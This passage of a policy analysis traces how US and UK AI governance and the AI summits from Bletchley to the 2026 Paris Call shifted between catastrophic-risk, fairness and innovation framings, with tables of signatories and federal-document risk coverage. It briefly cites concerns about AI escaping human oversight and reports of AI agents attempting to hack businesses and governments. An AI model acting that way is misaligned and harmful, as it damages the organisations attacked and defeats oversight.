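Friedler and Selbst found that the words "equity" and "bias" had disappeared. They were cautious about interpreting some of the other cuts, because the new memorandum is about a third shorter and its drafters may have removed some passages only to avoid repetition. For example, once there was only one category, a second instruction to monitor rights-impacting AI could have looked redundant.

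Some of the 2025 edits are too small to have been made to shorten the text. The 2024 text lists risks including "efficacy, safety, equity, fairness, transparency". In 2025 OMB reproduced the list, removing only "equity". A few lines later, it changed AI outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect" to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic".

The second edit matters more because discrimination law distinguishes between treatment and effects. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race. *Disparate impact* means using a rule that looks neutral but unjustifiably harms one group more than another, as with the Blueprint's example of a healthcare algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. In 2024 OMB told agencies to reduce disparities that led to "unlawful discrimination or harmful bias" or decreased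 equity, which could cover disparities that were lawful. The new instructions refer only to unlawful discrimination and to possible breaches of the law.

Three weeks after OMB issued the new memorandum, Trump narrowed what his administration would treat as unlawful. In Executive Order 14281, he said that disparate-impact liability "violates our Constitution". Friedler and Selbst reply that this misstates current law, and that disparate impact matters much more for algorithms than disparate treatment does. An official who followed both the order and the memorandum could find that a system had very unequal effects and still decide that the memorandum did not require a remedy.

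### Why so much of the memorandum survived

OMB could not simply have dropped the subject, because Congress had required guidance of this kind in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and again in a 2022 law. The 2020 act also mentions civil rights, and the 2022 law told OMB to draw on principles from an executive order that Trump had signed in 2020. Friedler and Selbst add that some senior officials had worked on AI policy before, including Lynne Parker, who served in both Trump administrations and under Biden. Starting again would also have meant repeating a lot of work, including a public consultation.

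The civil rights safeguards kept in M-25-21 are therefore weaker evidence of the administration's own priorities than they first appear. But the laws left OMB free to decide many of the details, and it chose to keep human appeals and the rule that agencies must stop using noncompliant systems.

OMB also kept the parts of M-24-10 that promoted AI. The government's rules for its own AI already emphasized innovation under Biden, and the new administration increased that emphasis. In their tables of actions, both memoranda require large agencies to publish a "strategy for removing barriers to the use of AI", but the new one cut the deadline from 365 days to 180. Biden's memorandum had created the post of Chief AI Officer, which at least 57 agencies had filled by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Trump's officials kept the post and gave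 its holders the job of championing their agencies' AI goals.

### The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards laboratory NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said these would allow joint research on how to evaluate "capabilities and safety risks" and reduce those risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies' models.

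Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The charge is odd because the institute's agreements with companies were voluntary.

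The center's tasks seem much less of a break with the past. CAISI would remain inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presents an advocacy group's response, which described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

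That description fits model testing better than it fits the rest of the mandate. Lutnick also asked CAISI to assess rival countries' AI systems and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. He did not mention bias, fairness or models that escape human control, although "demonstrable risks" could include such models if tests show the danger. The statement supports the renaming hypothesis for weapons and cyberattacks, but not for the whole catastrophic-risk framing.

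### The UK institute and bias

Britain had moved first when Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would start a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

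Both statements could be true only if the institute had never done much on bias. Kyle (2025) took roughly that position ten days later in *AI Security Institute*, telling Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities staff had "always focussed on". But when the previous, Conservative government launched the institute in November 2023, it said the institute would examine risks ranging from social harms like bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The institute's early evaluation plans also included effects on society. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a "significant departure" from the original mandate. That is a fair description of the mandate, but it does not show how much time the institute had spent on bias.

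Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the scope of its AI institute. He told The Independent it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with such harms (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

In a letter to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programs, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. The British government therefore did not abandon fairness when it renamed the institute, but it did separate fairness from catastrophic risk. The institute, the best-known government body on AI risk, was left with only catastrophic risk.

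In the letter, Kyle also kept the most speculative part of the catastrophic-risk framing. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he warned that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The AI Security Institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, and its stated mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

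Of the 2025 changes, the British one most closely matches the shift hypothesis, because officials kept an institution's work on severe risks and explicitly excluded bias from its remit. The American government did not choose between the two when it changed NIST's instructions to its research partners.

### NIST's instructions to its partners

NIST runs a consortium of companies, universities and other groups that help it develop ways to measure AI. In March 2025 *WIRED* reported that NIST had sent members a new agreement. EMEA Tribune's repost of the article, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, says the agreement no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members. NIST instead asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". It also removed from the agreement work on labeling synthetic content and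 tracing where content comes from.

The report therefore supports the claim that NIST dropped both terms, but the change concerned the skills it looked for in partners and did not ban the study of safety or fairness. NIST's later public documents are consistent with the report. In May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and said it would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. Members must sign an amended agreement that restricts their public statements about the consortium to a fixed text. That text, which appears in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, refers to "innovative and secure" AI and does not use the words "safe" or "fair".

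The consortium's work is clearer from its new task groups than from its name. NIST is restarting a group on chemical and biological security from the old consortium. Another group is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. Its listed subjects are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, and its goal is to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Anyone who identified fairness work by searching for "bias" would include this group, even though its description does not mention discrimination.

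It is harder to tell how much either subject lost in practice. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had never made the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements public. NIST expected activity to resume "in earnest" only in August 2026, so at least some groups had probably slowed or stopped their work.

### NIST's risk framework and the order on "woke AI"

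NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. In the Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change. Analysts at Georgetown University noted that the framework had never mentioned misinformation. White House officials may have been thinking of NIST's separate 2024 guide to generative AI, which does discuss misinformation, or they may have written the instruction without checking.

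The framework does recommend diverse teams for managing AI risk, so that part of the instruction applies to existing text. The framework also lists safety and fairness "with harmful bias managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The White House did not ask NIST to delete either, so an editor who followed the instruction literally could keep both. NIST's announcements about the consortium in May and July 2026 do not mention a revised framework, and it is unclear whether the agency has finished one.

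Trump acted more firmly against what he considered biased language models by signing Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the day he released the Action Plan. Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. He named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that developers must not build into the answers. He complained, among other things, about a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures of them. Contracts must require suppliers to pay for removing a model if an agency ends the contract because the model breaks these rules.

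OMB followed with guidance on such contracts in memorandum M-26-04 in December 2025. It is unclear how strictly agencies had enforced the order by late 2026. The order addresses political slant in language models, so it would not help a claimant whom a benefits system wrongly flagged unless such slant caused the error.

### The protection that civil rights statutes still give

Defenders of the 2025 changes can argue that people lost little legal protection, because discrimination is still illegal. A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so the federal housing, lending and employment laws that predate Biden's order still apply. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. OMB's memoranda never gave the public comparable protection. OMB states that M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations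 for the public", so a person who wanted to sue would have needed another legal basis anyway.

The argument is right about what the law forbids, but people may not be able to use the law. In Order 14281, Trump also told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, leaving more of that work to private lawsuits and the states. The loss of the notice duty matters because someone who does not know that software helped to decide a claim is unlikely to challenge the software. The statutes also contain no general right to choose a human decision-maker, which was one of the Blueprint's main ideas.

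Biden's reporting duty for large models had no such older law behind it. Rights and fairness therefore kept more legally binding protections, while work on weapons and cyberattack risks kept more visible institutional support. The table lists the main changes of 2025 and the consortium's new name, which dates from 2026.

| Framing | Dropped | Kept | Renamed or reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Reporting duty for the largest models; legal definition of a dual-use foundation model; "AI safety" in NIST's partner instructions | Voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers; DNA screening in federally funded research; British attention to loss of control | US AI Safety Institute to CAISI; UK AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute; AI Safety Institute Consortium to NIST AI Consortium |
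| Rights and fairness | General duties on notice and opting out; checks for proxies and group disparities; legal definition of algorithmic discrimination; "AI fairness" in NIST's partner instructions; bias in the UK institute's remit | Testing, human appeals and the duty to stop using AI that fails the requirements; civil rights statutes; Britain's Fairness Innovation Challenge | "Rights-impacting" to "high-impact"; "discriminatory effect" to discrimination "on the basis of a protected characteristic"; concern about "harmful bias" to concern about "ideological bias" |
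| Innovation | Biden's infrastructure order, six months after Order 14110 | Chief AI Officers; agency strategies for removing barriers to AI | Chief AI Officers described as champions of their agencies' AI goals |

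## What governments and critics did and said around the summits

Governments stopped mentioning fairness in the summit declarations after Bletchley, and at Paris in 2025 they mostly stopped mentioning risk. Open letters, a leaked draft, speeches, refusals to sign and what happened to earlier promises partly explain these changes, though the best-known explanation for the American refusal to sign at Paris is partly guesswork.

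### Objections to Bletchley's focus on frontier AI

Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organizations, experts and campaigners told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that it was "a missed opportunity". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. The signatories, who included Amnesty International, Mozilla and several trade union federations, thought the summit was too concerned with "remote 'existential risks'". They wrote that people were already losing jobs because of algorithms, facing unfair loan decisions based on their postcode, and living under biometric surveillance. They also objected to the guest list, because they thought the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules while the workers and communities most affected by AI had little say.

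Some critics did get in. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees includes the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The last of these still warned that the narrow focus "risks overlooking many other important AI harms", as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported. After governments had agreed the declaration, 11 of the organizations present published a letter of their own. They complained that the summit had neglected discrimination, economic displacement and exploitation, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*

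The organizers had answered this objection in advance in the UK government's introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that concentrating on misuse and loss of control was "not to minimise" bias, discrimination, misinformation or mass automation, which they considered national governments and existing international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, better placed to deal with. Sunak gave a separate reason for focusing on extreme risks. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* quotes him as saying that nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over existential risk yet, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialized.

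The discussions at Bletchley were broader than the critics had feared. Four of the eight roundtables on the first day were about risks, including one on harm to society. Its participants concluded that existing frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", according to the summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The roundtable on loss of control was more cautious. Its participants agreed that current models posed no existential risk and that nobody knew whether future ones could escape human oversight, but they thought the evidence was too weak to rule it out. GovInsider's *The UK's AI Safety Summit* reported that US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke about AI bias and misinformation as well as threats to humanity as a whole.

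Governments agreed to a narrower set of actions. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants wanted officials to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. But the main new projects were a scientific report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, and government testing of new models before their release. To promote inclusion, Britain and its partners also announced an £80 million program to support responsible AI in Africa. On discrimination and human rights, the UK and other governments welcomed a treaty that the Council of Europe was already negotiating.

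The treaty is the best evidence that the organizers meant what they said about other forums. Negotiators finished it in 2024, and the UK, the United States and the EU signed it that September. Still, the critics were right that the summit itself focused mainly on frontier AI.

### Who signed at Seoul, and what became of the thresholds

The G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul. Seventeen more countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, joined them in signing the ministers' statement the next day. The ministers' statement was much more explicit about severe risks, which evidently did not deter most governments from signing.

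China had signed at Bletchley and, according to the UK government, took part in the Seoul ministers' discussions on safety in person, but it was "not part of the agreements", as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. Neither account explains why. Beijing may have disliked the detailed language on severe risk, although it had accepted Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm six months earlier. It may equally have objected to joint work on testing, or to a process that the United States and its allies led. At least one Chinese company signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the same summit.

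At Seoul, ministers pledged to work on shared risk thresholds, and companies promised to set their own. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, explained that companies would not release a model whose risks exceeded their thresholds. They were also supposed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Many did, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, but they used the stage at Paris to present new products. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participants had hastily organized the sessions on company frameworks, which took place in hotels around the city.

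Governments did not produce shared thresholds at Paris, and they do not seem to have published any since. The Paris Call, an international declaration of November 2026, cites the companies' Seoul commitments but does not mention the ministers' promises. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it contains no shared risk limits either. Officials may have done some of the work in private, but as far as the public record shows, each company decides which risks are too severe, subject to its own country's law. The Seoul ministers used the strongest language on catastrophic risk in the summit series, and it is also the language that governments' conduct has fallen furthest short of.

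### The leaked Paris draft

France had changed the summit's agenda well before the new US administration took a position on it. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, written before the event, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) described the tracks that the French organizers had added on subjects such as work, innovation and culture. They thought the new tracks could bring in more countries but might also draw the series into wider social and regulatory disputes. They recommended keeping a core track on advanced AI, with a second one for public benefits.

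In the week before the summit, the news site Transformer published *Leaked*, which includes the full text of a 30 January 2025 draft of the statement. The draft's brief references to safety and risk are much the same as those in the final version, and it does not mention thresholds, weapons or loss of control.

RUSI's commentary cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted on no references to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The January draft already left out existential risk but referred to the other two, as did the final statement. American pressure therefore poorly explains why catastrophic risk was dropped, unless the organizers had guessed what the new administration would want. The organizers also had their own reasons to drop it. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction"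 and said there was "no evidence" for them.

Safety researchers reacted angrily to the leaked draft. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that it "says effectively nothing except for platitudes" and contained nothing concrete on government testing. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Civil society groups had also called the Bletchley summit a "missed opportunity", but for nearly the opposite reason.

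People worried about present harms also got little from the Paris summit. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, welcomed the planned observatory on AI's energy use but wanted stronger action on "systemic risks and group-based harms". Transformer pointed out that the draft did little on energy and jobs beyond setting up observatories. Ó hÉigeartaigh also found discussion of current harms "notably muted" at the event. The organizers had made room on the agenda by cutting back on catastrophic risk, but they did not use it to address discrimination.

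### Two refusals to sign

CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs that signed the final statement at Paris, one more than the list published with it. News coverage was mostly about the United States and the United Kingdom, which did not sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that several other countries from the Bletchley process had also refused.

Only the British government gave a clear reason for refusing to sign. A spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that the statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Three days after the summit, the government put "security" into the name of its AI institute, which fits this explanation. Its endorsement of the New Delhi declaration in February 2026 fits less well, because that declaration was hardly stronger on security. British ministers may also have wanted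 to avoid a public split with Washington, since both countries refused to sign in Paris and signed in New Delhi. This is an inference from two cases, and the government did not say so.

The usual explanation for the American refusal to sign is that Trump's officials objected to language on diversity and inclusion. CSIS cites unnamed reports that they disliked this language, along with the passages on the environment and multilateral cooperation. RUSI describes the diversity explanation as "widely speculated". Transformer had suggested before the summit that the diversity language might keep the Americans from signing. The explanation is still plausible, because Trump had ordered agencies to end diversity programs three weeks before the summit.

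Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is more direct evidence of what the administration wanted. "I am not here to talk about AI safety," he said. In CSIS's account, he warned that hasty legislation could kill the technology, and criticized EU law on online content and data protection for burdening American companies and encouraging censorship. He also ruled out working with authoritarian governments that used AI for surveillance and propaganda. That last point is about rights, but Vance directed it at foreign governments, much as the White House later did in the Action Plan. In the rest of the speech, he clearly framed AI in terms of innovation.

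The two governments refused to sign for different reasons. The British wanted more clarity on global governance, while the Americans reportedly thought there was already too much multilateralism. A tougher passage on national security might have suited both, since the Action Plan recommended testing models for weapons risks, but it would not have answered Vance's complaint about regulation. Neither government is reported to have objected to the absence of fairness or bias, so readers can't infer anything about the risk-versus-fairness framing from a headline such as "US and UK refuse to sign".

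Signing did not show that a government was committed to rights either. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced €50 billion in public funds to go with €150 billion from companies. Mark Scott's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (DFRLab, 2025) quotes Macron promising to "simplify" European rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Caroli noticed that Macron described the European model of AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and protecting children, and left out fundamental rights and safety.

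This evidence partly corrects the impression given by the word counts. The signatories' leaders spoke about innovation more at Paris than at Seoul and promised far larger sums, although the signatories did not write about it more often. The governments' conduct at Paris supports the double-loss hypothesis better than the text of the Paris declaration does.

### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

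Many of Bletchley's critics believed that governments have limited attention, and that talk of future catastrophe takes it away from people whom AI is harming now. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology and signed the attendees' letter, told Scientific American that a focus on long-term safety "might distract from the urgent need" to protect people's rights. In her view, effort put into rules for theoretical risks could go into laws on existing ones.

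Others put more emphasis on who benefits. Companies that help set the agenda may prefer to discuss hypothetical models rather than products that regulators could restrict immediately. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, worried that even a wide list of risks, including present ones, was "overly helpful to corporations" because it starts from what the technology might do wrong. She wanted regulators to start from what people are entitled to.

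Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that warnings about catastrophic AI risk distract the public from immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), they reported three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, committing to an analysis before collecting the data. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits. All of them then answered questions about how much various risks concerned them.

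The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate ones. Participants also started out much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. This is good evidence against a simple psychological version of the claim, that frightening people about one danger makes them forget another.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about governments, because officials have limited time. Someone who reads a headline can become more worried about weapons and stay just as worried about biased hiring software, but a minister who has time for only one bill has to choose, as does a summit host with two days of meetings. The experiments also measured responses to a few headlines, whereas officials hear from the same advisers and companies for years. The result still matters indirectly, because a politician who ignores present harms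 cannot easily blame public opinion if voters remain concerned about them.

Biden gave officials new duties on both weapons and discrimination in the same order, which is evidence against a strict trade-off between catastrophic risk and fairness. But the British government did make a trade-off when it dropped bias from its AI institute's remit, though it kept other programs on fairness.

The Paris summit's organizers had dismissed catastrophic risk, but discrimination did not return to the agenda, as it should have if catastrophic risk had been the main obstacle to discussing it. This suggests that economic rivalry was by then a bigger obstacle to fairness than fear of catastrophe was. The evidence is not conclusive, because too much else changed between 2023 and 2025, including the US presidency and the intensity of competition over AI.

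Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted part of the critics' reasoning about limited attention, but he argued after Paris that security risks needed their own process, because a summit trying to cover extreme risk, economic growth and inclusion at once would produce weak results on each. The Bletchley organizers had made much the same argument.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

Macron returned to catastrophic risk 21 months later. On 9 November 2026 he brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

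Official sources differ on which governments signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The Canadian page states that the list is still open, so the Dutch one may be later. The wording slightly supports this, since the Dutch copy and the one in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include "verification" in a list of urgent tasks, and the Canadian copy does not. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms that Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the meeting and mentioned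 the risks of AI, but not that he signed.

Stanciuc reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part but did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The signatories therefore included neither of the two countries with the most advanced AI industries, which had not happened at any earlier summit in the table.

| Country | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris Statement, 2025 | Paris Call, 2026 |
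|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | On the Dutch list only |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| France | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The Paris Call describes harms similar to those the Seoul ministers described. Signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They also acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from models whose weights anyone can download. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training, and to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

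The signatories wrote repeatedly about adoption but did not mention human rights, bias, discrimination or privacy. They described their ambition as laying "the necessary foundations for safe adoption", which makes safety partly a means to wider use of AI. The White House had justified research on controlling AI in much the same way.

The contrast with February 2025 reflects more than any change of heart in Paris. The earlier summit had a broad agenda and more than 1,000 participants, while the 2026 meeting was a small one about frontier models, with the companies that build them as signatories. By late 2026, people worried about catastrophic risk could also point to incidents as well as forecasts. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) links leaders' growing concern to cases in which AI agents had tried to hack businesses and governments,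 sometimes successfully.

Rights came up in Paris that week in connection with children. The day after the Paris Call, the Élysée published its *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), a charter on making AI safer for children, linked to a coalition for their rights and protection. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported that speakers at the Paris Peace Forum wanted children never to be exposed to untested models. Macron had again put frontier risks and harms to particular people into separate texts. The titles and stated aims of both texts offer little to adults harmed by biased systems, such as someone wrongly refused a loan.

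## Whether larger sets of laws and policy documents show the same pattern

The texts compared so far are among the best known in AI policy and may not be typical. Presidents and summit hosts write partly for an audience, while most AI policy consists of bills, procurement rules and agency guidance that few people read. Several research teams have sorted hundreds of these documents by subject. In the largest collection, discrimination and dangerous capabilities get roughly equal coverage, but the totals are of little use for tracking change over time.

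### How MIT coded more than 1,000 documents

The largest project uses AGORA, the Georgetown archive. According to its founding paper, *Introducing AGORA*, the archive held several hundred documents at its trial launch in July 2024 and covered US federal law especially thoroughly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which catalogs the dangers of AI, worked with Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to sort the collection. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 950 documents in a pilot. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update that covers more than 1,000.

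A language model scored each document on 24 kinds of risk. A score of 1 means no mention, and 2 means a brief mention without specific measures. A 3, or "good coverage", usually requires at least a paragraph that sets out measures and clear procedures. A bill that only lists bias among AI's dangers would get a 2, and one that explains how agencies must test for it would get a 3. Unlike a word count, the scale distinguishes a passing mention from a detailed provision.

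There is little evidence so far on how closely the model's scores match human judgment. In the pilot, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, as CSET reported, and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six documents are too few to estimate the model's error rate across a thousand, though they may be enough to pick the best of five models. According to a summary by Steven (2026), the team later replaced a five-point scale with the three-point one and rewrote its prompts to make the model less overconfident. A systematic validation study is still under way, the researchers say on the project page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*.

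The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model is biased toward finding coverage of a risk where a document contains only general language about governance. It also rejected the high ranking of "governance failure" because the model did not interpret the category well enough. The other four risks in the top five were security weaknesses in AI systems, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency.

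### Discrimination and dangerous capabilities in 684 federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used the scores for 684 enacted and proposed US federal documents whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with good coverage |
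|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12% | 32 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 21 | 3% | 1 |

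Dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop weapons or deceiving people, come up more often than discrimination. But when federal drafters raised discrimination, they were more likely to go into detail. Of the documents that mention it, 43% have good coverage, compared with 33% for dangerous capabilities. The numbers of documents with good coverage are nearly equal, at 40 and 37.

Far fewer documents, only 38, mention loss of control, meaning AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes. Biden's concern in Executive Order 14110 about models that evade human oversight was therefore unusual for a federal document. Even fewer documents mention sharing the benefits of AI, the main theme of inclusion language.

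The balance also depends on what counts as a right. Adding privacy would put rights and fairness well ahead of dangerous capabilities, although the privacy category also includes leaks of company secrets. Surveillance and disinformation share a category that 130 documents mention, and the total does not show how many of those documents were about surveillance.

A labeling error makes the count for one catastrophic risk uncertain. Hung and colleagues count 112 documents for cyberattacks and weapons and 160 for fraud and scams, but their appendix swaps the definitions of these two risks. If the counts match the definitions rather than the names, the figure for cyberattacks and weapons is 160.

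The two largest categories in the table belong to neither framing. Security weaknesses are mostly ordinary problems, such as hacking. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe AI. Given the model's known bias, some of the 251 documents in this category may only urge the United States to win the race. MIT's list of risks has no category for growth or national advantage, so the scores cannot show whether a focus on innovation displaced the other framings.

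Federal documents also refer to national security far more often than to the settings where people apply for loans and homes. National security appears in 415 of them, health care in 170, finance in 93, and real estate and rental in 48. In a survey of 272 experts that Hung and colleagues used for comparison, the typical respondent rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks. AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that do not mention AI, such as the Fair Housing Act, so the counts understate legal protection against discrimination.

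Hung and colleagues pooled six years of documents, from well before the Blueprint to the end of Trump's first year back in office, so their totals would not show a fall in attention to discrimination after 2022. They also gave every document equal weight, so a major executive order counts the same as a section on research fellowships in a flood-monitoring bill. Many of the documents never had legal force or no longer have it. Steven reports that in the wider MIT collection, only 44% of the documents classed as binding law are currently enacted, while 43% are defunct and 12% are proposals.

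Even so, the data suggest that famous texts give an exaggerated impression of how much attention governments pay to frontier AI. Most documents in the collection refer to AI systems or models in general, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative found little emphasis on frontier systems. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post from April 2026, scored only 21 instruments. Alignment and control had the highest average score, 1.04, while human and societal risks averaged 0.35. The post's different list of risks may explain part of the contrast, but a selection of prominent texts will contain more about frontier models than an archive full of ordinary bills.

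### Telling safety from national security

The renaming hypothesis is particularly hard to test by machine. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) sorted 883 AGORA documents by main aim: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, or safety and security. They split the texts into 200-word passages and used a language model to measure how close each passage was in meaning to written definitions of the aims. Each document's score came from its closest passage.

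The researchers then had two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, sort the same documents. All three methods produced broadly similar counts of civil rights documents but differed on which documents were mainly about safety and which were mainly about national security. Even the 20 policies the researchers had chosen as examples of safety and security scored slightly higher on national security (54.7 out of 100) than on safety (53.3).

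Carvão and colleagues think safety and national security really do overlap, because protecting AI systems from hackers serves both. If so, a count that showed safety falling and national security rising after 2025 might reflect the relabelling of much the same work, or a different choice of model. Their method also measures whether a subject is present, not what the law does about it, so a clause exempting the police from a rule on bias could score as high on civil rights as the rule itself.

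### Government and company policies in 2024

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) shows how the two concerns stood before Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110. It is based on a line-by-line reading of eight government policies and 16 company policies, done without language models because they might introduce errors. It lists 314 specific risks found in these texts, sorted into 45 broader groups. The government texts were two European Union laws, five Chinese regulations and standards, and Biden's order, the only American one.

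In 2024, discrimination was one of the few AI risks that the United States, the European Union and China all recognized in writing, although they did not necessarily mean the same thing by it. The others included privacy violations, automated decisions about people and the unsafe operation of autonomous systems, but not helping people make weapons.

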